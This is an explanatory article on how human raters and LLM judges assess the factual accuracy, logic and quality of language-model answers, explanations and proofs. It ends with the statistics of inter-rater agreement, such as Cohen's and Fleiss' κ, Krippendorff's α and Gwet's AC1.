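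A small language model split the 170 answers into claims. It replaced pronouns with names, restored missing links of time, cause and comparison, and revised the claims so raters could check them objectively. One claim in the ambulance answer became "Calling an ambulance in Japan normally incurs a fee", which makes sense on its own.

Niwa and colleagues next fixed the sources by listing 1,397 web domains that raters could rely on, including those of government bodies, universities, newspapers, broadcasters and companies. They left out blogs, because it is often unclear who is responsible for them, and two fact-checking sites, because an article there might already contain the verdict. For each claim, a model wrote a search query, and raters received up to ten of the resulting pages from the listed domains. All the raters working on a claim saw the same pages, which makes their verdicts easier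 to compare, but they could all miss evidence on a page outside the list.

Each verdict applies to a reference time, normally the date the researchers collected the evidence. The reference time for the ambulance claim was 15 February 2026. The researchers classified 46% of the questions as having answers that could change with time.

Three professional raters then judged every claim. They read the question and the whole answer, went through the candidate pages in order, and stopped when they could decide. They recorded the page and the passage they had used, and chose one of five labels:

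- **Supported**: the evidence shows that the claim is correct.
- **Refuted**: the evidence shows that it is incorrect. Raters also marked the smallest stretch of words that would need rewriting.
- **Not enough information**: the claim states a fact, but the pages don't settle it.
- **Unevaluable**: nobody could check the claim even in principle, as with "The government should be more transparent."
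- **Unclear**: the claim is too garbled to understand.

A second label recorded how much the claim mattered to the question. A "main" claim answers the question in whole or in part, a "sub" claim adds related information, and an "irrelevant" claim does neither. The statement about the ambulance fee is a main claim, while a remark about what the receiving hospital may charge would be a sub claim.

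After removing duplicates and unclear items, Niwa and colleagues had 1,913 claims, an average of 11.3 per answer. The final labels were 929 supported, 250 refuted, 559 with not enough information and 175 unevaluable. Of the claims the raters could settle, 79% were correct, but the figure falls to 53% if claims with not enough information count as failures, as they would under FActScore's formula. A claim-level score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers report how they counted the claims raters couldn't settle.

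According to the importance labels, only a quarter of the claims answered the question. Among claims that the raters could settle, 22% of both main and sub claims were wrong, so weighting claims by importance would barely change the average for the whole collection. It could still change a single answer's score a great deal, as in the bridge example. Weighting can also affect how researchers rank checkers. Of the six models that Niwa and colleagues tested as checkers, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, 74.6%, when the models could read the relevant part of the cited page. On main claims its accuracy was only 67.0%, behind three of the other models.

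### When one verdict outvotes two

When the three raters disagreed, Niwa and colleagues let a single verdict of "supported" or "refuted" override two of "not enough information". The researchers took a majority vote only when "supported" and "refuted" verdicts conflicted, and two further raters discussed the few cases that these rules couldn't settle.

A good argument for the rule is that one rater may find a decisive sentence that the other two miss. If such a sentence exists and each rater has a 70% chance of finding it, at least one of the three will find it 97% of the time, but a majority will find it only 78% of the time.

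The argument depends on the passage being decisive. If no page settles the claim, and each rater has a 10% chance of reading too much into a merely related passage, the claim gets an unjustified label about 27% of the time under the evidence rule, compared with about 3% under majority voting. These figures are illustrative and hold only if the raters err independently. The two raters who chose "not enough information" may have read the same passage and correctly found it too weak, but the rule treats them as if they had overlooked it.

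It also assumes that a "supported" verdict comes with evidence, but one instruction makes an exception. If a claim says that something has not happened, and none of the candidate pages reports that it has, raters label the claim "supported" without recording a passage. Niwa and colleagues give the example of a claim that Japan's weather agency has not announced extreme heat for a particular month. The verdict is sensible when the agency's own site is among the pages, since such an announcement would probably appear there. But one rater who treats the lack of a report as support could override two who think it proves nothing.

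Niwa and colleagues tested their labels by giving two new raters 50 of the claims, along with the passages that the original raters had used. Both raters' labels matched the originals on 94% of the claims, which suggests that the passages usually support the labels. The test is weaker evidence about disputed claims, because the sample was small and the researchers did not report separately on claims where one rater's verdict had overridden those of two others. The new raters also had no way to discover that another page contradicted the chosen passage. One safeguard would be to show the passage to the two overruled raters and let them reconsider. This would add little work, because the original raters had already recorded the passages.

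The rating took 294 hours and cost about $14,600. On average, the three verdicts on each claim together took nine minutes and cost $7.50, which is roughly $85 for an answer of average length.

### Marked errors: basketball reports

Marking errors doesn't require anyone to divide the text beforehand. Craig Thomson and Ehud Reiter developed an error-marking protocol for basketball reports of about 300 words, generated by software from game statistics. *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text* (Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan, 2023) describes the protocol in full and applies it to 90 reports from three systems. The raters were American graduates working through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They first had to pass a test on a report whose errors the researchers already knew.

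Each rater received a report in a Word document, with links to a website of basketball statistics. Raters had to underline or colour every error, assign it to one of six categories, and give a correction or an explanation. They judged the text against what had really happened, whether or not the software had access to that information. Most of the examples here come from one report, which contained ten errors in its first four sentences.

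| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Name | Monday, for a game played on a Wednesday |
| Number | 59 points in the first half (the team scored 46) |
| Word | A "strong" first half by a team that was losing |
| Context | Isaiah Thomas "added" 15 points, as if for the winning team (he played for the other side) |
| Not checkable | A player's average over the season, which would take too long to work out |
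| Other | A phrase that makes no sense |

The context category is for statements that are literally true but misleading. Thomas did score 15 points, but a reader would think he scored them for the winners.

The number of errors can depend on how a rater chooses to repair a sentence. Suppose a report credits Lou Williams with 30 points and six rebounds, when those were another player's figures. A rater can mark the name, which makes one error, or both numbers, which makes two. The instructions are to choose the repair with the fewest errors, but it isn't always easy to find. In one sentence that had confused two players, one rater marked seven errors after deciding that it described Goran Dragić, while another marked nine after deciding that it described Williams. Some sentences made so little sense that raters struggled to mark specific errors. In others, the marking depended on how raters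 understood a word, because some people take a team's "frontcourt" to mean three players and others two. A glossary didn't fully solve this, since raters who thought they knew the word had no reason to look it up.

Three people marked each report. A curator then compared their work and kept the errors that at least two of them had found, even if they had marked different words. For 57% of the errors on the resulting list, all three marked exactly the same words and chose the same category. Individual raters found between 82% and 87% of the errors that survived a later check, and any two raters together found at least 95%. These rates are probably too high, because the list omits any error that all three raters missed.

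For this protocol, Thomson and colleagues report precision, the share of a rater's marks that later checkers upheld, which was between 92% and 98%. They can't calculate an ordinary confirmation rate because nobody counts the correct statements in the unmarked text.

The three systems averaged 24, 19 and 17 errors per report. Reports by human writers averaged 4.8, but most of those were statements that the raters couldn't check. Human writers often based such statements on watching the game or following the team. According to the researchers, the systems had no such information, so their uncheckable statements were nearly always false. Without uncheckable statements, the average is 1.6 for human reports and 16 for the best system. Studies that compare human and generated text in this way should therefore report uncheckable statements separately.

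An error count also doesn't measure how serious each error is. Thomson and colleagues point out that if a player had nine rebounds, reporting ten may be worse than reporting eight. Ten can give him a "double-double", a mark of a good all-round game, and the report may then praise him for something he didn't achieve.

Marking a report cost about $30 for three raters, far less than the $85 for an average answer in JSFactCheckBench, largely because raters can answer most questions about a basketball game from one website, while the Japanese raters had to search up to ten pages for each claim. Software can reduce the work further. In a 2021 competition, the best entry highlighted suspicious words before a person made the final decision, and it found 84% of the listed errors. Researchers now also use LLM judges. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*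 (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) used two LLM judges to apply a set of error categories to texts about weather, sport and other subjects, and used people to validate the results.

### What splitting an answer loses

Raters who judge claims separately can miss errors that depend on context. The sentence about Isaiah Thomas becomes the claim "Isaiah Thomas scored 15 points", which is true, but the sentences around it in the report created a false suggestion about his team.

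Chiang and Lee studied a more serious version of the problem, in which a text combines facts about different people with the same name. They asked a model from Meta's Llama 2 family for a biography of Dick Hanley. It wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the date of death to an American football coach. Wikipedia supports both facts, so the biography had a FActScore of 100%, although it described a man who never existed.

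Their solution, D-FActScore, still splits the text into facts but changes how raters check them. Raters first read the biography without using Wikipedia or their own knowledge, and decide how many people it appears to describe. They group the facts that seem to be about the same person, find the Wikipedia page that best fits each group, and check every fact in the group against that page alone. In Hanley's case all the facts form one group, so some of them fail whichever page the raters choose. A biography of the explorer John Hemming included education details from two other men of that name, and its score fell from 100% to 71%.

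To see how common such mixtures were, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia. They gave the models passages that could be about any of these people, and had raters score some of the resulting biographies. For two open models, D-FActScore was 8% to 16% lower than FActScore. The names were chosen to cause confusion and the models date from 2023, so these figures are weak evidence of how often current models make the mistake. But any method that checks each fact against a whole encyclopedia will pass such a mixture, whichever model wrote it.

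Better splitting can prevent some of the loss. When Niwa and colleagues' splitter restores a causal link, the raters have to check the link as well as the two events it connects. The raters also read the whole answer before judging a claim, which helps them see what the claim means in context. But context can also bias a checker. One small open model labelled 93% of the claims "supported" when its prompt included the question and the answer, up from 54% without them, although it was told to judge only the target claim. Niwa and colleagues saw a strong shift in the same direction in all four open models but little effect on the accuracy of the two commercial ones. They did not test whether context biases human raters in the same way.

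Splitting an answer into smaller parts doesn't help raters report omissions, because a missing warning isn't a claim and has no words to mark. In the broadcasters' study, journalists found a significant lack of context in 14% of answers, which they could report because they had a separate question about it.

### Whether smaller units raise agreement

Raters should agree more often on smaller units, because one sentence contains less to weigh up than four paragraphs. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with answers to 100 medical questions that patients had submitted to a health app. Each question had three answers, one from physicians, one from GPT-4 and one from a Llama model. Six other physicians rated the answers, and three of them judged each one.

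The physicians rated answers in two ways. In one, they rated the whole answer on its correctness, its relevance to the question, and whether it communicated the risks. In the other, they rated the same qualities for up to six randomly selected sentences per answer, each highlighted within the full answer. The table gives the physicians' agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect. The sentence ratings have two values because the researchers calculated agreement both for single sentences and after combining each answer's sentence ratings into one verdict.

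| Quality | Whole answer | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

Physicians agreed more about correctness when they rated single sentences instead of whole answers, but much less about relevance. This is probably because, as Bologna and colleagues also suggest, a physician can usually judge whether a sentence is true from the sentence itself, while its relevance depends on the rest of the answer. Advice to drink plenty of water, for example, may be useful or padding in a reply about fever, and physicians rating that one sentence can reasonably differ. Risks are even harder to rate because the rater has to notice what is missing. The two ways of scoring risks gave such different results that the researchers drew no firm conclusion.

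The gain in agreement on correctness is large, but three physicians who share an outdated belief can agree about a sentence and all be wrong. The physicians said that rating sentences let them judge more accurately, though they found whole answers easier and less tiring to rate.

Rating sentences also took about twice as long, at 460 seconds per answer compared with 239. Bologna and colleagues found that ratings from three sentences per answer correlated strongly with those from six, at about half the cost. Rating only three sentences works for comparing systems over many answers, but is less safe for deciding whether a particular answer is fit for a patient. When the researchers combined sentence verdicts, one incorrect sentence failed the whole answer, and a small sample can easily miss that sentence. If one of an answer's eight sentences is wrong, a rater who sees three at random will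 miss the error five times out of eight.

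## Rating explanations: quality, logic and accuracy

Models often give reasons for their answers, and raters may have to judge the reasons too. Checking every claim isn't enough for this, because the statements in an explanation can all be true while the word "so" between them is wrong. Raters can make three separate judgements about an explanation:

- **Quality**: it is clear, relevant to the question, and complete enough to be useful.
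- **Logic**: each step follows from the ones before it.
- **Accuracy**: each statement in it is true.

Here, as in logic, an explanation is "valid" if its steps follow, so a valid explanation can start from a false premise and reach a false answer. In everyday speech, "sound" also means that the steps follow, but logicians call reasoning sound only if it is valid and its premises are true.

### Five explanations of one answer

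Suppose a user asks whether the Golden Gate Bridge still had the longest suspension span in 1970. The right answer is no, because a bridge with a longer span opened in New York in 1964. The table shows ratings for five invented explanations.

| Explanation | Answer | Quality | Logic | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A longer bridge has stood in New York since 1964, and 1970 is later than 1964. So no." | Right | Pass | Pass | Pass |
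| "No suspension bridge had a longer span until 1981, and 1970 is earlier than 1981. So yes." | Wrong | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| "The bridge opened in 1937, and 1970 is 33 years later. So no." | Right | Incomplete | Fail | Pass |
| "The bridge is orange and has six lanes. So no." | Right | Irrelevant | Fail | Pass |
| The first explanation again, after ten true sentences about fog | Right | Padded | Pass | Pass |

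A rater who looks only at the final answer would reject the second explanation and accept the rest. A rater who judges accuracy would also catch the second, but would have to know or look up when the record was broken, because the error isn't apparent from the wording. The third is easy to accept by mistake because its dates and answer are right, but its reasoning is wrong, since a bridge doesn't lose a record by ageing. A method that splits the text into claims and checks each one would give both the third and the fourth full marks.

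Some errors are failures of both accuracy and logic. "1964 − 1937 = 37" is both a false statement and a wrong step, so instructions need to specify where raters should record it. They also need a rule for later sentences that depend on the error. If the next sentence turns 37 years into "nearly four decades", it follows from the previous step but is false. Raters who mark every affected sentence will report more errors than raters who mark only the first, even if they agree about what went wrong.

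### One label for the whole explanation

The simplest scheme gives each explanation a single label. In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) tested sixteen language models on news articles paired with summary sentences that contained a known error, such as a changed date or name. The models had to decide whether the sentence agreed with the article and explain why. Hired raters then labelled more than 3,600 of the explanations without knowing which model had written them.

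In one example, the article reported that Mary Berry, a judge on a television baking show, would leave when it moved to Channel 4, but the summary called her "he".

| Label | Meaning | What a model wrote about the Berry summary |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | The whole explanation accurately describes an error | "He" should be "she" |
| Partially correct | It describes a real error but adds something wrong or unrelated | It also objected that Berry had cited loyalty to the BBC, which the article confirms |
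| No explanation | It gives only a verdict | "No" |
| Unrelated | It discusses something other than consistency with the article | It quoted a line about the show's return |
| Incorrect | It doesn't identify a real error | It claimed that the article never mentions Berry's announcement |

Cohen's κ was 0.72 on about 200 explanations labelled by more than one rater. Only three models (GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and Bard) gave a correct explanation more than half the time. GPT-3.5-turbo was 5–10% more accurate than Claude v1.3 on yes/no verdicts but produced only about half as many correct explanations. These models are obsolete, but testing only verdicts would still miss such a difference.

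Separate labels for different failures are also useful. Two of the models, MPT-7B-Chat and text-davinci-003, explained the error correctly in 21% and 24% of cases, respectively. When text-davinci-003 failed, it was much more likely to give no explanation, while MPT-7B-Chat more often gave an incorrect one. Laban and colleagues argue that a missing explanation may be better than a plausible but wrong one, which can mislead a reader. But their "incorrect" label covers both false statements and invalid logic, so the results can't show which was more common.

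Rating the explanations also exposed mistakes in older human labels. In a second test set, AggreFact, GPT-4 rejected 101 summaries that earlier raters had accepted. A rater read GPT-4's explanations and found that 80 identified a real error, at least in part. At least 6% of the labels in that set were therefore wrong.

### Separate questions about each explanation

In *ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024), raters answered eight questions about each explanation instead of assigning one label. The researchers collected 3,500 explanations of answers to multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. People wrote some of them, and GPT-3.5 wrote or polished others. About 700 crowd workers took a qualifying test, and the researchers eventually chose 28. Five raters judged each explanation. The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's α, another measure of agreement beyond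 chance.

| Question | Agreement (α) |
|---|---|
| Which answer does the explanation support? | 0.87 |
| Does it show the difference between the answers? | 0.78 |
| Is it relevant? | 0.66 |
| How good is it overall, from one to five stars? | 0.61 |
| How much new information does it give? | 0.44 |
| Does it contain anything unnecessary? | 0.43 |
| Are its facts generally true? | 0.40 |
| Is it well written? | 0.37 |

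Raters agreed closely on which answer an explanation supported, but much less on whether its facts were true. One likely reason is the wording, since people can differ about what is "generally" true of everyday life. Another is that raters rarely found anything false, and a few disagreements lower α sharply when nearly every item has the same label. Most raters judged the facts true in 84% of the explanations and false in 4%.

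One explanation shows why separate questions help. The test question was whether a woman woke because of sleeping pills or her husband's snoring. GPT-3.5 wrote that taking sleeping pills is a direct cause of waking, while snoring is an indirect one. Raters marked this explanation as well written, relevant and clear about the difference between the answers, but they also marked it as false and gave it one star.

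The star ratings reflected new information more than truth. When Brassard and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict the stars from the other ratings, new information accounted for 58% of its predictive power and truth for 20%. Truth might count for more in a collection with more false explanations. Raters answered eight questions, none about whether each step follows. The closest was about which answer the explanation supports, but an explanation can clearly favour an answer without proving it.

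Researchers can also give raters a task that uses the explanation instead of asking for their opinion of it. Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2024), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, took model-written explanations of fact-checking verdicts and removed the citations to one piece of evidence. Raters then selected the sentences that should cite it. If their choices matched the original citations, the explanation had probably used that evidence correctly. GPT-4's explanations scored best, with 0.74 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed sentences and wrongly chosen ones. A low score can mean a bad citation or a careless rater. The task also tests only whether a source supports the explanation, not whether the explanation is true or logical.

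### Grading mathematical proofs

In a mathematical proof, the premises come from the problem, so graders mostly judge logic and completeness. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 people graded 5,062 proofs by six language models. All had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of their country's selection for it. They saw the problem, an official solution where one was available, and the proof without the model's name. They marked each proof correct or incorrect and explained why in writing. The guidelines defined how much a correct proof could leave out, and graders could decline a proof that was too convoluted or outside their expertise.

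Two graders judged about a tenth of the proofs and gave the same verdict on 90.4% of them. If each grader makes a mistake with probability $p$, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$(1-p)^2 + p^2 = 0.904$$

This gives $p \approx 0.05$, so each grader would be wrong about 5% of the time. The true rate is probably higher, because two experts may well overlook the same subtle gap and agree on the wrong verdict. The formula also treats both kinds of mistake alike, although most disagreements arose because a grader had overlooked an error. If all of them arose this way, each grader would have missed about 9% of the faulty proofs, which made up 57% of the collection.

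Faulty proofs usually look finished. Dekoninck and colleagues analysed more than 1,700 incorrect solutions and found only 114 that stated the model could not solve the problem. Some faulty proofs also reach the correct final answer. On problems where that answer could be checked separately, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its score when graders also required a valid proof, and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%.

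High agreement on pass or fail can be misleading when most proofs fail. In the set that Dekoninck and colleagues used to test LLM judges, 36% of the proofs were correct, so a judge that failed every proof would have matched the human labels 64% of the time. GPT-4.1 did worse, matching them 61.4% of the time. GPT-5, voting over five attempts, matched them 90.8% of the time, about as often as two human graders matched each other.

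A scale with partial credit can separate gaps in logic from gaps in writing. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) had 48 experts grade more than 1,300 proofs of university-level problems as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1. A proof with a fundamental logical failure scored 0.25, while one with a lapse in exposition scored 0.9, which was also the pass mark. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Many proofs in analysis scored 0.75 because they looked plausible but contained a fatal gap, such as confusing two kinds of convergence. LLM judges can miss such gaps. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge in the study, passed 38% of the proofs that the experts had failed.

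Written rules don't fully settle how much a proof may leave out. In complex analysis, the experts seem to have accepted proofs that omitted standard steps, while some LLM judges penalised the omissions. In other cases, the experts took off 0.5 or more when a proof used an advanced theorem to avoid the main difficulty, although this penalty was explicit only in a second set of rules, which Gonzalez and colleagues gave to the LLM judges.

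Competition graders work from a marking scheme that awards points for particular steps. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), two experts used such a scheme to score 48 solutions from 0 to 7. They graded alone and wrote a justification for each score, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on one grade per solution. The researchers measured agreement on the independent scores because the final grades don't show how much the experts had first differed.

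### Finding the faulty step

A rater can reject a faulty explanation without finding the fault. Asking raters to identify the exact step where the error occurs is a harder test, and two recent studies used it to compare ways of displaying a model's reasoning.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, recruited 129 undergraduates and excluded four who had worked unusually fast or slowly, leaving 125. Each student checked ten explanations of school maths problems, deciding whether each was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. One was correct, and the other nine each contained a different type of planted error, such as a miscalculation, a missing step or a wrong unit conversion.

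The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four formats. One was plain text. The other three were interactive and showed the reasoning as text, as simplified computer code, or as a graph with arrows connecting the quantities.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step found | Average time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
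| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

Raters did better with all three interactive formats than with plain text, both at reaching verdicts and at identifying faulty steps. The differences among the three were small enough to be due to chance, as were the differences in time between any two formats. The gain may not come from the graph itself, because the interactive formats also added a summary of the problem, colours for the quantities, and a layout that kept the question in view.

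The verdict scores are weak evidence, because a student who called every explanation wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group averaged. That student would have scored 50% if correct and faulty explanations had been given equal weight. The figures for finding the faulty step are more convincing, since a student can't locate an error just by calling every explanation wrong. But each student saw only one correct explanation, so the study provides little evidence about how often students reject correct ones. Zhou and colleagues report the same test statistic and p-value for verdicts, faulty steps and time. This is very unlikely for three different measures and suggests a reporting error, though the separate comparisons between formats have different values.

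In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of organising the reasoning and also measured false alarms. They recruited participants through announcements in university classes and analysed the results of 50. GPT-5 wrote the explanations, which covered arithmetic, factual questions that combined several sources, and logic puzzles. For the error-finding task, each participant saw one problem in all six formats, with some explanations correct and others containing one planted error. Participants later chose their preferred format.

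| Format | False alarms | Faulty step found | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.5% | 60.0% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
| Step-by-step reasoning with a score for agreement among several attempts | 12.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
| A plan, then the solution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |
| A series of smaller problems | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |
| A general template, then the solution | 17.4% | 52.2% | 14% |

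Plain steps scored best on both measures of accuracy. The most popular format, a plan followed by the solution, had more than twice as many false alarms as plain steps, and participants located the error in it only 57.1% of the time. Participants most often named the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors. They located most errors in it, but it also produced the most false alarms.

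These percentages come from at most 50 verdicts per format, split between correct and faulty explanations, because each participant judged each format once in this task. False-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% would match two out of 26 and five out of 24, a difference that could easily be chance. The larger gaps in finding the faulty step are less likely to be chance, but the formats weren't all tested on the same questions. For the factual questions, the researchers planted errors only in the smaller-problems and template formats. Participants who had already seen a correct version of a problem could also have used it to spot the error in another version.

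The studies seem to disagree about plain text, but they varied different things. Zhou and colleagues kept the same reasoning and added tools for following it, while Lim and colleagues had the model organise the reasoning differently, which also changed its wording and length. Navigation tools may help, while plans and templates may mainly add text to check. Participants in the second study also disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer (α between 0.11 and 0.37, depending on the format). This makes logic harder to judge, because raters who can't tell what a step is for will struggle to tell whether the conclusion depends on it.

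### Whether one impression colours the rest

Asking about several qualities is useful only if raters judge each one separately. In Chen, Chen and colleagues' *XplainLLM* (2024), 50 people without special training rated 20 explanations of models' answers on seven qualities. Raters tended to trust explanations more when they found them easier to understand (a correlation of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Trustworthiness correlated almost as strongly with accuracy, at 0.68. Average accuracy ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.87 when the model's answer was right and 0.64 when it was wrong.

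Careful raters should give lower accuracy ratings to arguments for wrong answers, since these usually contain something false. The drop in understandability ratings, from 0.91 to 0.74, is more suspicious, because a wrong argument can still be clear. The raters may have let the wrong answer lower their opinion of everything else, or arguments for wrong answers may be harder to follow. Correlations can't distinguish between these possibilities.

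A better test would change one quality and check whether ratings of the others change. Brassard and colleagues came close by having GPT-3.5 rewrite some poorly written explanations to improve only their fluency. In one collection, the share of explanations rated well written rose from 34% to 72%, and the average truth rating rose from 0.23 to 0.39 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the rewrites covered only part of the original collection, and the scale counts "not applicable" as −1, so turning a garbled sentence into a readable true one would raise its truth rating even if raters were unbiased.

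The same raters considered 97% of GPT-3.5's explanations for one set of questions well written, but only 1% clear about the difference between the answers. For a set of handwritten explanations, the figures were 57% and 96%. The raters scored both sets highly for truth, so awkward writing did not lead them to reject most of the handwritten explanations as false. These results suggest that raters can separate qualities that are easy to see in the text, but they are probably more open to influence when they can't easily check whether a statement is true. Using a different rater for each judgement would stop one from influencing the next, but it would cost more, and a rater assessing accuracy would still see how well the explanation was written.

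### What proof checkers leave for people to judge

Proof checkers such as Lean are programs that accept a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Someone must first translate the problem and the proof into the checker's language, which Gonzalez and colleagues describe as costly at scale. People then don't need to check the steps, but they do need to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. In their study, some models simplified a problem about arbitrary graphs by assuming the graph was finite. If the formal statement contained that assumption, a checker would accept a correct proof of the easier theorem.

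People also have to judge whether a reader can follow the proof and whether it explains anything. Outside mathematics, they have to check the premises as well. Given the false premise that no suspension bridge had a longer span than the Golden Gate Bridge until 1981, a proof checker would accept the conclusion that the Golden Gate still held the record in 1970.

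## How agreement between raters is measured, and what it shows

When two people judge the same claims, researchers can compare their verdicts without knowing which claims are true. This makes agreement an easy check on human ratings, but the usual measures, such as κ, depend on more than how often raters agree. For example, two people who gave the same verdict on 90 out of 100 answers can have a κ of 0.80 or 0.23.

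### Percent agreement and Cohen's κ

Percent agreement, $p_o$, is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it can be high even if neither rater reads the text. Two raters who each accept 90% of claims at random will, on average, both accept 81% of them and both reject 1%, so they will agree on 82%.

Cohen's κ, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for the agreement that such habits would produce by luck:

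$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_{Ak}\, p_{Bk}$$

Here $p_{Ak}$ is the share of items to which rater A gives label $k$, and $p_{Bk}$ is the same share for rater B. Their product is the chance that both raters would give an item label $k$ if they labeled independently. Summing these products over all labels gives the expected agreement $p_e$. If the raters agree less often than expected by chance, κ is negative.

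Suppose two raters judge two sets of 100 answers, one balanced between correct and false answers and one lopsided.

| Verdicts | Balanced set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "correct" | 45 | 88 |
| Both say "false" | 45 | 2 |
| Only rater A says "false" | 5 | 5 |
| Only rater B says "false" | 5 | 5 |

Percent agreement is 90% in both sets. In the balanced set, each rater calls 50 answers correct and 50 false, so

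$$p_e = 0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.50, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.80$$

In the lopsided set, each rater calls 93 answers correct and 7 false, so

$$p_e = 0.93^2 + 0.07^2 \approx 0.87, \qquad \kappa \approx \frac{0.90 - 0.87}{1 - 0.87} \approx 0.23$$

In the lopsided set, the raters would agree about 87 times just by accepting nearly everything, which leaves little room to do better. Statisticians call this combination of high percent agreement and low κ the kappa paradox. It matters for factual accuracy because most claims in a good model's answers are correct, so real sets of verdicts are often lopsided. Valjakka and colleagues' κ of 0.81, however, came with 90% agreement on answers that were split almost evenly, much like the balanced set.

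A lopsided set also makes κ unstable. If rater B changed one verdict, so that the raters jointly flagged three answers instead of two, κ would rise from 0.23 to 0.35. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal reasoning extracted from court judgments, describes the same problem. Most of its two raters' quality scores fell into one category, which made κ a poor guide to agreement. For a count of the reasons behind citations, where the values were well spread, κ reached 0.91.

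### More raters, missing ratings and scales

Cohen's κ compares two particular people. Fleiss' κ works for any number of raters, and the people can differ from item to item as long as each item gets the same number of ratings. If each item has $m$ ratings, and $n_{ik}$ of them give item $i$ the label $k$, the agreement on that item is the share of pairs of raters who match:

$$P_i = \frac{\sum_k n_{ik}(n_{ik} - 1)}{m(m-1)}$$

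If two of three raters call a claim correct and one calls it false, only one of the three pairs of raters agrees, so $P_i$ is 1/3. The average of $P_i$ over all items replaces $p_o$ in the κ formula. The chance term becomes $p_e = \sum_k \pi_k^2$, where $\pi_k$ is the share of all raters' ratings that use label $k$.

Fleiss' κ pools the raters' labels, which hides differences in strictness. If rater B alone had flagged all ten disputed answers in the lopsided set, Fleiss' κ would stay at 0.23 because the pooled shares would be the same. Cohen's κ would rise to 0.26 because it uses each rater's own shares, and two raters who flag answers at different rates should agree less often by chance.

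Krippendorff's α starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average difference between two ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average difference between any two ratings in the collection. For plain labels the difference is 0 or 1, while for numerical scores it is usually the squared distance. Items can have different numbers of ratings, which suits crowd work, where some people skip items or drop out. With two raters and no missing ratings, α is nearly the same as Fleiss' κ. α is 0.80 for the balanced set and 0.24 for the lopsided one.

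Cohen's κ also has a weighted form for ordered scales, in which a near miss costs less than a wide one:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{j,k} w_{jk}\, o_{jk}}{\sum_{j,k} w_{jk}\, e_{jk}}, \qquad w_{jk} = (j-k)^2$$

Here $o_{jk}$ is the share of items that got score $j$ from one rater and $k$ from the other, and $e_{jk}$ is the share expected by chance. Ahmed, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) used this form in *BanTMedQA* for medical questions from Bangladesh. Two doctors rated eight models' answers to 600 questions on a five-point scale from completely incorrect to completely correct. They gave the same score to only 62.5% of the answers, but their scores were at most one step apart on 93.8%, and the weighted κ was 0.76. An unweighted κ would have counted "completely correct" against "mostly correct" as a full disagreement.

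### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 for lopsided data. It has the same overall form as κ but a different chance term. With $K$ labels,

$$\mathrm{AC1} = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k \pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

Gwet assumes that raters guess only on items they find hard, and that a lopsided set of verdicts suggests there are few such items. For yes/no labels, the estimated share of guesses is $4\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of "correct" verdicts, and guesses are assumed to match half the time. In the balanced set, the formula treats every verdict as a guess, so chance agreement is 0.50, the same as for κ. In the lopsided set, it treats about 26% of verdicts as guesses, so chance agreement is 0.13 and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.13)/(1 − 0.13), or about 0.89.

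The chance terms in Cohen's κ and AC1 move in opposite directions as labels become more even, so the choice of measure can change the apparent trend in a study. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) compares four language-model systems that searched company filings for limits on debt. When the researchers changed the rule for which documents counted, the share of positive cases rose from about 22% to 25%. Cohen's κ rose slightly and AC1 fell slightly in all six pairs of systems.

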